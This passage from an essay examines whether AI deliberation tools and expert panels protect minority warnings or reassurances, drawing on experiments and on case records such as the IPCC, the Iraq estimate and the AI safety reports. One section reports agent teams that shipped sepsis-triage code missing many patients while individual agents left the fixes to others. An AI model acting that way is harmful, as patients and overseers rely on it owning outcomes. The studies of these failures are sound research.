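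Although the group statements gave minority views extra weight, majorities still grew more often than minorities. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority 20% to 26%. In the first set of groups, the share with everyone on one side rose from 23% to 39%. When other groups only read and rated each other's opinions, without a group statement, their level of agreement didn't change. The tool therefore preserved dissent in the wording but reduced the number of dissenters. That may be a good outcome if they were persuaded, but it matters to anyone who wants a standing minority on a safety panel.

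Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the AI pushed people in a political direction. They ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Groups whose AI-written statements leaned toward agreeing with a proposal were not reliably more likely to move that way.

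That result counts against a strong slant, but it can't exclude a modest one. Also, all five shifts were toward agreeing with the proposal as worded. If people likewise shifted toward agreeing with "AI companies should pause development", the tool would appear to favor caution. If they did so with "AI companies should continue development", it would appear to favor the opposite. A test for slant would have to use both wordings.

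### What summaries and debates leave out

Summaries can also lose minority views when no one is trying to reach agreement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found this for people who described their own opinion as unusual. It used a dataset called DeliberationBank, which contains 3,000 opinions on ten questions and ratings from another 4,500 people, each of whom wrote an opinion and then judged how well a summary captured it. The researchers trained their scoring model on those ratings because ordinary language models were inaccurate at this task. The best ordinary model had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with the human ratings, less than half that of the trained model.

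*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also measured the gap a second way, using software to pick out the 10% of opinions with the most unusual content. These scored about 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on how AI changes life. When people identified themselves as the minority, the gap was much larger for tariffs than for AI. The size of the gap therefore depends on how researchers define the minority.

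People who thought their view was unusual often wrote tentatively. One wrote that the effect of tariffs was unclear and that more data was needed. The researchers suggest that this explains the first kind of gap, because summaries leave out opinions expressed with less confidence. On an AI panel, a summarizer that drops hedged views might drop warnings more often, since a warning such as "we don't know enough to release this" is tentative. But the opposing view can also be hedged, as in "I haven't seen convincing evidence of danger." The tariff dataset records whether each writer was positive, negative or neutral, so researchers could check whether summaries represent the two sides equally well, but the main results combine the two sides.

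When language models discuss an issue among themselves, much more goes missing. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, built a test called DelibTrace to follow individual facts through a discussion. They broke 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual claims, and marked a claim as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. Each AI agent received some of the claims and a starting position, yes or no, and the agents discussed the question for three rounds.

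By the end, between about a fifth and almost three-quarters of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's answer, depending on the model, the topic and who could communicate with whom. Discussion itself caused much of the loss. On news stories, agents running on GPT-4.1 lost 68% of the critical facts when they all read each other's answers, but 19% when they went through three rounds without interacting. The facts that survived tended to be more general. A warning that depends on a particular test result, such as "the system completed four of the five steps", may end up as "some risks remain", which is much easier to dismiss. A reassurance that depends on a particular result can lose its detail just as easily.

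The agents' positions also converged, often on the answer that the underlying model gave when the researchers asked it directly. In most settings, the final majority matched that answer 65% to 76% of the time. Some of these matches may only mean that both answers were sensible responses to the same case. But if a model favors holding an AI system back when asked alone, several copies of it discussing the question would probably drift toward that position too, even if half of them started on the other side. A lone dissenter's chances would then depend on which side the model already favored, although the discussion rules were neutral.

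When Wan and colleagues told the agents to be stubborn, more of them stayed on their original sides, but the number of facts that survived barely changed. A tool that reports only that the panel is still split nine to one can therefore seem to preserve dissent when it has lost the dissenter's reasons.

They also tested what happens when a dissenter is wrong. One agent received false information and an opposing position, while the others received true but incomplete facts. The false information appeared in 59% of the final group outputs, although the same model had recognized every false claim when it could read the whole article. Giving a lone dissenter more influence therefore helps only if someone also checks the dissenter's claims.

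### When software speaks for the dissenter

An AI system can also take part in a discussion among people. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports an experiment with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. The groups had to choose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and reputation, and told the juniors to prove themselves with bold decisions. The juniors believed that the seniors would decide whether to give them a bonus.

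Each group made one decision without AI and the other with it. In half the groups, the AI system posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also relayed private messages from the group's junior member, which it rewrote as if they were its own ideas.

Juniors who could use the relay sent about as many messages to the group as juniors without AI, but wrote longer ones, averaging 709 characters in total instead of 578. That increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The juniors' rating of how comfortable they felt expressing opinions fell from 4.25 to 3.17 out of 7. Some had expected the group to take their point more seriously if the AI made it, and felt intimidated when the seniors ignored it. Only 12 juniors used the relay, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

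In all 24 groups, the dissenter was a junior member who wanted to take a risk, and the cautious seniors outnumbered and outranked the junior. The experiment therefore tested whether the tool helps a minority that opposes caution. It didn't help much, since groups chose the option the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. A cautious junior facing three bold seniors might do better, because the jury experiments suggest that raising a doubt can be easier than answering one, but she might do worse if the seniors saw her as an obstacle. Repeating the experiment with the junior's and seniors' instructions swapped would show which.

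The direction of the AI's own counterarguments depended on the majority's view. The software summarized the group's emerging consensus and then generated questions that challenged it. Since the majority was cautious, those questions in effect favored risk. In a company where most of the panel wants to release a system, the same instructions would produce arguments for holding it back.

Another system introduces views that are missing from a group's discussion. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues used a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people to create profiles of typical opinions on climate policy. After each round of discussion, the AI chose a profile that no one had represented and presented evidence for the objections such a person would likely raise. When the AI did this, fewer participants moved further in the direction their group already leaned than when a different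 AI looked for common ground.

Xia and colleagues tested only 16 students, so their design is promising but not yet established. The software could help a citizens' panel on AI that happens to include no one who favors faster development. But it compares the panel with the public, so if the public mostly wants strict regulation, it will have many cautious profiles to offer a panel of AI engineers and few profiles of people who favor faster development to offer any panel.

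### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

Most of these tools depend on somebody having an objection. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied what happens when nobody looks for the problem. They gave the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model, and the researchers tested five models.

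One job was to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. A program that kept to the budget would miss at least half of the cases.

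The researchers scored safety as the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. With two other models the gap was about 35 points, and with the remaining two it was 5 points or less. The second job was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation while attracting as many views as possible. On that job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points.

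Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams as safe as the single agent. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably work, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow programmers or the manager, even when they were asked to look specifically for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system was not reliable either.

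Safety scores rose most when the manager both named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for everyone. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
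| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Without the document, the lead did slightly better than a single agent on the sepsis job, although it made no difference with one of the five models. On the recommender job, it had almost no effect. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, the model with a clear gap between the team's and the single agent's ethics scores, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's.

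The transcripts help to explain the sepsis result. Programmers in ordinary teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't see that it was missing patients. When they did see it, they were less likely to fix it, and some treated it as another agent's job. When the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the safety lead's estimated benefit shrank by about three-quarters. The researchers didn't assign those behaviors at random, so this supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

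The single agent was usually safer than the team even though nobody had appointed it safety lead, so caution doesn't always require an assigned role. The agent had the whole job, so it alone was responsible for the result. The problem seems to arise when a group divides the work and leaves no one in charge of the outcome. Many panels work this way, with one member checking for biological risks, another for cyberattacks and nobody for how the dangers combine.

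The safety lead also had much more power than a dissenter who only has a right to be heard, because it could rewrite the other agents' work without persuading them. The experiment therefore supports giving one person both the duty to look for danger and the authority to act on it. It offers less support for a tool that merely displays objections, and the disappointing results for mutual review are evidence against relying on such a tool.

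The experiment also doesn't show that warnings need more help than reassurances, because its arrangements included a safety lead but no cost lead. An agent with the authority to enforce the $1,000 limit might have moved the program just as far in the other direction. The safety score can't settle the question, since a program that treated every patient would score perfectly while costing four times the budget. A company that appoints someone to look for dangers but nobody to look for the downsides of delay has chosen to favor caution. It may have good reasons, but the preference comes from that appointment, not from the general practice of protecting dissent.

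### Could models or their prompts favor warnings?

A prompt can bias a deliberation even when the rest of the procedure is neutral. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* suggests that before a vote, an AI system might ask, "Which risk increases if we choose option A, and how will we manage it?" If option A is always the majority's preference, the question challenges both sides equally. But if the software asks it only about releasing a system, and treats waiting as doing nothing, the panel will list the dangers of release but not the disadvantages of waiting.

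Even when the software asks about the risks of both options, the word "risk" may suit one side better. People who warn against release naturally talk about risks, while people who favor it often talk about benefits, such as faster medical research. To answer, those in favor have to reword the loss of those benefits as a risk of waiting. "What could we lose if we choose this option?" would be easier for both sides to answer.

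Models may lean one way even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people discussed politics with several language models. The models hadn't been told to persuade anyone, but the conversations made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. This doesn't show that current models favor caution about AI or list dangers more readily than benefits, and none of the experiments on deliberation tools described above measured that.

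Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argues that training a model to have no effect on opinion would be a mistake. Such a model would have to avoid good arguments, or even hide facts, whenever they might change someone's mind. A summary that makes readers more cautious is therefore not necessarily biased, because the arguments for caution may be better.

As an alternative, Stray proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective. People can say yes without agreeing with the answer. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides can reach together.

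Suppose 95% of people who want a pause approve of one summary, but 60% of those who oppose a pause do. A second summary gets 70% approval from each side. Stray's standard favors the second. Multiplying the two rates, as Polis does with agreement, would favor the first, by 0.57 to 0.49. Stray's standard also doesn't depend on how many people are on each side, so 10 opponents of a pause count as much as 90 supporters.

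Suppose a third summary got 95% approval from one side and 71% from the other. Both sides would like it better than the second summary, but Stray's definition would rule it out because it requires the same percentage on each side. It seems more sensible to choose the summary with the highest approval from its less satisfied side, which would be the third.

Approval has other weaknesses as a measure. People might withhold it to get more space for their side, and they can approve of a summary that omits a fact they never knew. Someone also has to define the sides, even though a person can be cautious about one AI policy and not another. Maximum equal approval is still a useful standard for a tool that only displays dissent, because it measures whether both sides got a fair hearing without requiring a decision about which should win.

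### A swap test for AI tools

To find out whether a tool itself favors one side, researchers could extend the swap test from numbers to arguments. They would collect a few hundred written opinions on one decision, such as whether to release a particular AI system, with equal numbers for and against. They would match the two sets for length, detail and confidence, and ask people from both sides to judge the quality of the arguments. Otherwise, a difference in the results might only mean that one side had written better.

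The researchers would then build pairs of imaginary panels. One panel in each pair would have nine opinions in favor of release and one against, and the other would have the reverse. Over many pairs, every opinion would appear both as the lone dissent and as part of a majority. Half the panels would answer "Should the company release the system?" and half "Should the company hold the system back?", in case the tool favors whatever the question proposes. The researchers would run the tool on each panel several times, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt.

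For each opinion, they would measure how many of its critical facts survived, as in DelibTrace, and whether people who held it thought the output included it fairly, as Stray suggests. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 1, for two possible tools.

| | Warning, alone | Warning, in majority | Defense of release, alone | Defense of release, in majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
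| Tool B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In both tools, a lone warning scores 0.60 and a lone defense of release scores 0.50, but for different reasons. In Tool A, being in the minority lowers the score of a warning by 0.10 and that of a defense of release by 0.20, so the tool protects cautious minorities better. In Tool B, being in the minority lowers both scores by 0.10, so the tool treats minorities equally. But it gives warnings more space whether they are in the minority or the majority, which suggests that the fault lies in the model or the prompt. A designer could try to correct Tool B by rewording the prompt, but correcting Tool A would require changing how it handles minorities.

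Measuring the output would still not show whether a tool changes decisions. To test that, researchers would need groups of real people who hold the views in question, some with a lone member who warns against release and some with a lone member who defends it. Half of each kind of group would use the tool and half would not, since lone warners might be more persuasive even without it. Members would vote before and after the discussion, and the tool's tilt would be the difference between how much it helped lone warners and how much it helped lone defenders.

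Such a study would have to be large. If lone warners using the tool changed the result in 20% of groups and lone defenders did so in 10%, researchers would need about 200 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five people per group, that is 2,000 people, not counting any groups without the tool. For comparison, the experiment with juniors and seniors had 96 participants, and the tests of the Habermas Machine had 5,734.

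The study should also survey the losing side on whether they accept the decision. In the experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions*, all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used a display of other people's views and experiences considered the decisions more legitimate. If an AI panel's tool had that effect on people who lost after arguing for release, but not on people who lost after warning against it, the tool would favor one side even if it never changed a vote.

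## Case records: what dissenters said when institutions let them speak

Some institutions have given their members a right to dissent for years, and some of what those members wrote is now public. These records show which side used the right and sometimes whether anyone listened. Unlike experiments with volunteers, they show what people do with the right when a real decision and their own careers are at stake.

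Several of the best-known cases come from outside AI. In them, a "warning" is an objection that the majority underestimates a danger, and a "reassurance" is an objection that the majority exaggerates one.

### Ireland's two notes

The British government commissioned the scientific report that countries had supported at Bletchley Park, and appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated one member of a 32-person advisory panel. A separate group of researchers wrote the text.

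The rules for the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the chair the final say on content, including its wording. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they could not block anything.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described the future of general-purpose AI as highly uncertain, with very good and very bad outcomes both possible. Experts disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were. The conclusion nevertheless invoked the precautionary principle as a reason to put resources urgently into understanding and addressing the risks. Under that principle, a serious possible harm can justify action before the evidence is complete.

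Ciarán Seoighe, of the research funder Science Foundation Ireland, was the only one of the 32 panel members to use the report's "Differing views" appendix, and submitted two notes. In the first, Seoighe called the general tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did, so the report would have less influence on them.

The second note asked future editions to cover generative AI's effects on education, democracy and the spread of information, along with the regulations that might limit the damage. It also asked for more on human rights assessments before companies develop and deploy AI systems, and called their absence a significant omission.

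Seoighe's two notes point in different directions. The first sounds reassuring, although someone who wanted strict rules could also worry that despair stops people from acting. In the second, Seoighe asks for more checks on AI before release, which counts as caution, so recording Ireland simply as a vote against alarm would misread half of what Seoighe wrote.

The silence of the other 31 members does not show that they agreed. The contributors said they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major". Some panel members worked for governments and may have hesitated to put their country's name beside an objection. The rules also offered the appendix only to the panel, so the writers and senior advisers could not record dissent there. One of those advisers was Thomas Dietterich, the critic of the AI Impacts survey.

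Bengio excluded company representatives from the interim report, explaining that he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest. That is a good reason, but the exclusion also kept out some of the people most likely to find the report too gloomy.

Seoighe's objection about rights seems to have had an effect. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), he said the team in Britain had addressed it in later versions. He also said Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group, although the full report lists her as a senior adviser. There is less evidence that the complaint about tone changed anything. By then Seoighe said the report's purpose was to find out what could go wrong.

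Neither note contained a prediction, so events can't prove either right or wrong. Many objections on AI panels will also contain no prediction, since people often disagree about emphasis or about what a report leaves out.

### Later panels without an appendix

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, repeated that the contributors disagreed about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them, but its table of contents lists no section for differing views. The 2024 rules, which also covered this edition, allowed dissent in footnotes, so the missing appendix doesn't prove that every panel member was satisfied. Companies could now comment on drafts, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

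The contents of the 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), list no such section either. The old rules no longer applied by then, because they covered only the interim report and the first full one. A British government page about the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still stated in July 2025 that the report could note dissenting views. But the 2026 edition describes the panel as having given "technical feedback only". The writers considered the comments they received and decided which to use.

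That edition also shows how a dissenter can win a point and later lose part of it. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to risks that arise in the most capable systems, dropping the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They presented it as a complement to work on broader concerns such as human rights. They made these changes for reasons of scope, and other bodies may well cover those subjects better. Still, a reader of the 2026 edition wouldn't learn that a panel member had called the neglect of rights assessments a serious gap.

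The United States had a member on the panel in 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 list has none. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. It gave no public reasons, so nobody can tell whether its departure was a dissent against caution. It may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international agreements, as it did from several others at the time. Ireland, by contrast, stayed on the panel in 2024 and explained its dissent in two paragraphs that anyone can assess.

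The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has 40 authors. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which must document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. According to the report's disclaimer, the text represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The table of contents lists no section for individual members' objections.

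The disclaimer would be true whether each of the 40 disliked a different minor sentence or 15 of them rejected the same central finding. One central finding is that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Some members may have thought this too strong and others too weak. Readers can't tell, so they can't judge which side lost more when the panel settled on its wording.

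### Prizes for challenging a funder

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave heavily to AI safety work and now operates as Coefficient Giving, paid people to disagree with it. In March 2023, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) announced an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants had to address either how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by January 2043 or how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe through loss of control, if AGI arrived by 2070. The organizers defined AGI roughly as AI that can learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

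The wording of these questions favors neither side. But the judges' own estimates, which Open Philanthropy published, ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. The majority in this case was therefore already worried about AI.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries, and most of the six argued for less worry. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize of $50,000 for an essay on financial markets. The essay argued that if investors expected AI to bring either enormous growth or extinction within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should be higher than they were. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for disputing an analogy with human evolution that some researchers had used to argue that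 AI's abilities would suddenly outrun the methods that keep it safe.

David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that AI would, by default, become deceptively aligned, meaning that it only pretends to share its developers' goals. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people probably poses no existential danger. Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about each step in a risk calculation affects the total, and concluded that a low-risk future was more likely than the usual averages suggest.

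Zach Freitas-Groff's essay is harder to classify as for or against caution. It compared AI with past cases to find a starting estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and its estimates of the chance that AGI would take control of humanity's current resources ranged from 5% to 60%. Afterward, Freitas-Groff considered AI more important than before and extinction in particular less likely.

The foundation awarded a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its persuasion tournament, in which superforecasters rated the extinction risk far lower than AI specialists did. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI. The foundation hadn't funded the tournament, but two months after it ended, the foundation recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

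Some readers found the list alarming. One was upset that the foundation appeared to be growing less worried just when the problem had become most urgent. Another assumed the foundation had not meant to give that impression but wanted the judges to explain which arguments had changed their minds. A third pointed out that without an explanation, nobody could tell which parts of the essays the judges had found useful and which they had rejected.

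The announcement did warn against reading too much into the results. The judges didn't endorse every argument, they sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected, and a different panel might reasonably have chosen different winners. Replying to readers, Schukraft added that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own view, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the foundation was. The essays had not changed the judges' collective view very much.

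This explains why the winners disagreed with the judges, but it doesn't fully explain why they disagreed in the same direction. An essay arguing for a 90% chance of catastrophe would also challenge a judge who believed 20%, and one essay posted under the contest's tag argued that doom was the default outcome. Explaining the direction would require knowing how many of the 135 entrants argued for less worry, and the announcement doesn't include that breakdown. If half did and the judges ignored direction, there would be about an 11% chance that five or more of the six winners argued for less worry. If 80% did, the chance would be about 66%.

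The pool of entries was plausibly lopsided. The machine learning researchers in the surveys put the risk at about 5%, the bottom of the judges' range, so most informed people who disagreed with the judges would have been less worried. But Schukraft had expected most entries to come from people who shared the foundation's basic outlook, and those people might disagree in either direction.

A prize for changing the sponsor's mind helps whichever side the sponsor disagrees with. If a technology investor who thought AI was harmless ran the same contest, the prizes would presumably go to people warning about AI. The contest's rules favor neither side, but the foundation that paid for this one was worried about AI, so most of the money went to people arguing against alarm.

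It is too early to say whether the winners were right, since the first question can't be answered until 2043. The essay on interest rates described what investors expected in early 2023. The rapid progress in AI since then doesn't refute it, because the investors may have been wrong.

### Two messages from American diplomats

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Staff who disagree with a policy can use it to write to the department's leaders. The policy planning office must reply, and the rules forbid reprisals. The channel, like the AI panel's appendix, gives dissenters a hearing but no power to block decisions.

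In June 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to object to American policy on Syria. President Obama was fighting the Islamic State there and pursuing negotiations, but he had refused to attack the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The diplomats wanted limited air and missile strikes on those forces to push Assad toward a settlement. The message reached the press within days. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of the signatories, but Obama didn't order the strikes.

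We can't know whether the diplomats were right, because the United States never tried what they proposed. President Trump ordered brief strikes in 2017 and 2018 to punish particular chemical attacks, not as part of a plan to force negotiations, and the war continued. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, but that doesn't show what American bombing would have achieved eight years earlier.

The 2021 message was about Afghanistan. On July 8, President Biden said a full Taliban takeover was highly unlikely. On July 13, about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the city could fall soon after American troops completed their withdrawal on August 31. They asked the government to start evacuation flights by August 1 and to speed up the paperwork for Afghans who had worked with the Americans. Kabul fell on August 15, so the staff were right about the danger and, if anything, too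 optimistic about the timing.

The department said that Secretary of State Antony Blinken had read the message and that some of the measures were already under way. The first flight for Afghan visa applicants left at the end of July. But most of the evacuation happened in the chaotic two weeks after the city fell, so the warning didn't lead to the early, orderly departure the dissenters wanted.

The Kabul message is easy to classify as a warning, but the Syrian one is harder. Its signers feared a disaster if nothing changed, yet their remedy was to bomb a government that Russia was defending. They opposed caution if it means avoiding military risks, but arguably supported it if it means preventing mass deaths. AI panels face the same difficulty when a member opposes a pause on safety grounds.

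### The dissent on Iraq's nuclear program

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Most judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear program and could have a bomb within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. By custom, an agency that rejects part of a joint estimate can print its own view in the document.

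The bureau wrote that the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case" that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. Other agencies thought the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The bureau thought they were probably for artillery rockets, and the Energy Department's experts agreed that the tubes weren't meant for centrifuges. The bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

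This dissent was reassuring, and it proved correct on the nuclear question. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. But the bureau did not dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles of either.

The dissent failed to stop the war, perhaps partly because of how the agencies presented it. A Senate investigation in 2004 found that the bureau's doubts about African uranium appeared in a box about 60 pages from the main discussion of the subject. The short public version of the estimate reported that most specialists thought the tubes were for enrichment, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers didn't learn that the doubters included the government's leading experts on centrifuges. Few members of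 Congress appear to have read the full classified text before they voted to authorize force.

Displaying the dissent better might still not have been enough. President Bush argued that the country could not wait for "final proof" that might arrive as a mushroom cloud, which implies a low threshold for going to war. Suppose an official's threshold was a 10% chance that Iraq was building a bomb. If reading the bureau's dissent cut the official's estimate from 60% to 20%, the official would still choose war. Only a claim that the danger was close to zero would have changed this official's mind, and that is much harder to defend than the bureau's claim that the evidence was inadequate.

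A lone defender of an AI release is in a similar position when the panel will refuse any release whose danger it puts above 2%. She can be right that the evidence of danger is poor and still lose. But in Iraq, acting on the alarm meant starting a war, which nobody could undo. A low threshold for responding to danger leads to restraint only if the response is mild or reversible.

### Climate science: dissent in both directions

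The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes the most influential summaries of climate research, and governments approve the key findings line by line. In 2007 it projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. This headline range left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought the published research gave no basis for estimating them. The text mentioned that faster ice flow might add another 10 to 20 centimeters and that a larger rise was possible.

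Later that year Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who had helped write IPCC reports, and three colleagues criticized this approach in the journal Science. They argued that a process built around agreement can leave out unlikely but very damaging outcomes, so policymakers might mistake the top of the published range for the worst case. They wanted the IPCC to explore uncertainty more fully and explain where and why experts differed.

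The majority here accepted that climate change was dangerous, and the dissenters warned that the majority's summary was still too mild. Later IPCC reports moved toward the dissenters' view. In 2013 the projections included changes in ice flow, and the top of the likely range rose to 98 centimeters. In 2021 the IPCC said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two meters by 2100 under very high emissions. New measurements and better models would have raised the projections anyway, so the article can't explain the whole change. The dissenters were right that the headline range had left out something important, but nobody can say yet whether the sea will rise as far as the worst projections.

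In 2025 dissenters on the other side got a government platform. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five authors known for doubting parts of the climate consensus: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. In a report published that July, they argued that warming would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emission cuts might do more harm than good. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report the same day in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare.

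More than 85 climate scientists responded with a review of over 400 pages, in which they accused the report of misrepresenting research and choosing evidence selectively. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. Expert reviewers rejected the dissenters' main conclusions, though a few of their points have wider support, such as their doubt that the highest emission scenario is still realistic.

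Environmental groups sued over the department's closed process for setting up the group, and Wright dissolved it that September. The agency completed its repeal in February 2026, relying mainly on legal arguments about its powers. The report helped launch the policy change, but it isn't clear that the change depended on it.

Both sets of critics complained that the consensus hid legitimate disagreement, but their remedies differed. Oppenheimer's group wanted the IPCC to show more of the range of expert opinion alongside its main findings. Wright's department commissioned a separate assessment written entirely by five dissenters.

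A government could do the same with AI by appointing five people who are sure that AI will cause a catastrophe, or five who are sure that it won't. Such a panel might produce useful arguments, and it need not be an attempt to manufacture doubt. But readers couldn't learn from its report how common those arguments are among experts or how well they stand up to replies.

### Why famous cases can't give a success rate

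The share of these dissenters who were right would be an unreliable figure to apply to AI, because the cases are not a random sample. Dissent Channel messages are confidential, so the public usually hears of one because somebody leaked it. The press reported the Kabul warning four days after the city fell. If the Afghan government had lasted another year, few people would have heard of the message.

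Bostrom and colleagues raised a similar doubt about people who act alone, and simple arithmetic shows how serious it can be. Let *r* be the share of all dissents that prove right. Let *k* be how many times likelier people are to remember a dissent that proved right than one that proved wrong. The share of remembered dissents that were right is then

*r* × *k* / (*r* × *k* + 1 − *r*).

Suppose three-quarters of the dissents people remember were right. The table shows what share of all dissents could have been right, depending on how selective memory is.

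| How many times likelier people are to remember a dissent that proved right | Share of all dissents that proved right |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 75% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 27 | 10% |
| 57 | 5% |

The same famous cases could exist whether most dissenters are right or 19 out of 20 are wrong. Collecting more famous cases doesn't help, because the new ones were selected in the same way.

The filter also lets through more correct warnings than correct reassurances. After a disaster, journalists and official inquiries look for whoever predicted it, but when a reassurance proves right, usually nothing happens and nobody investigates. People remember the dissent on Iraq because the government acted on the false alarm and the war did so much damage. If President Bush had decided against invading, the bureau's judgment would have been just as correct, but hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies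 would know of it.

Unnecessary restrictions on AI will often do harm that is hard to see, such as delaying a medicine by two years. A lone panel member who correctly opposed such a restriction is unlikely to become famous for it. People who judge dissenters by the stories they know will therefore tend to overrate warnings compared with reassurances.

One bias works against warnings, because a warning that people heed in time to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing computers that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Some of the spending probably was unnecessary, but we can't tell how much from the lack of serious failures.

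A fair comparison would need a complete list of dissents, including the forgotten ones. Each dissenter would need to have said, before the outcome was known, what they expected to happen, by when and with what probability. Seoighe's notes would not qualify because they contain no predictions. The Kabul message comes much closer because it named a danger and a rough date. The dissents in joint intelligence estimates would be a good place to start, since the agencies print them whether or not they turn out to be right. Many of those estimates are still secret, however.

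AI companies could keep such lists for their own release panels, but they would need many entries to compare warnings with reassurances. If 10% of warnings and 5% of reassurances proved right, researchers would need about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A panel that recorded ten dissents a year would take almost 90 years to collect both sets, so companies would have to combine their records.

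## Rules that protect warnings more than reassurance

Nobody has the records that would show whether lone warnings prove right more often than lone reassurances. Many institutions favor warnings anyway, because they consider a missed danger worse than a needless delay. Some require whoever wants to go ahead to prove that doing so is safe. Some let any worker stop a job but allow only a designated person to restart it. Others protect employees from retaliation only if they report a danger or a broken law.

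### Who had to prove what before Challenger

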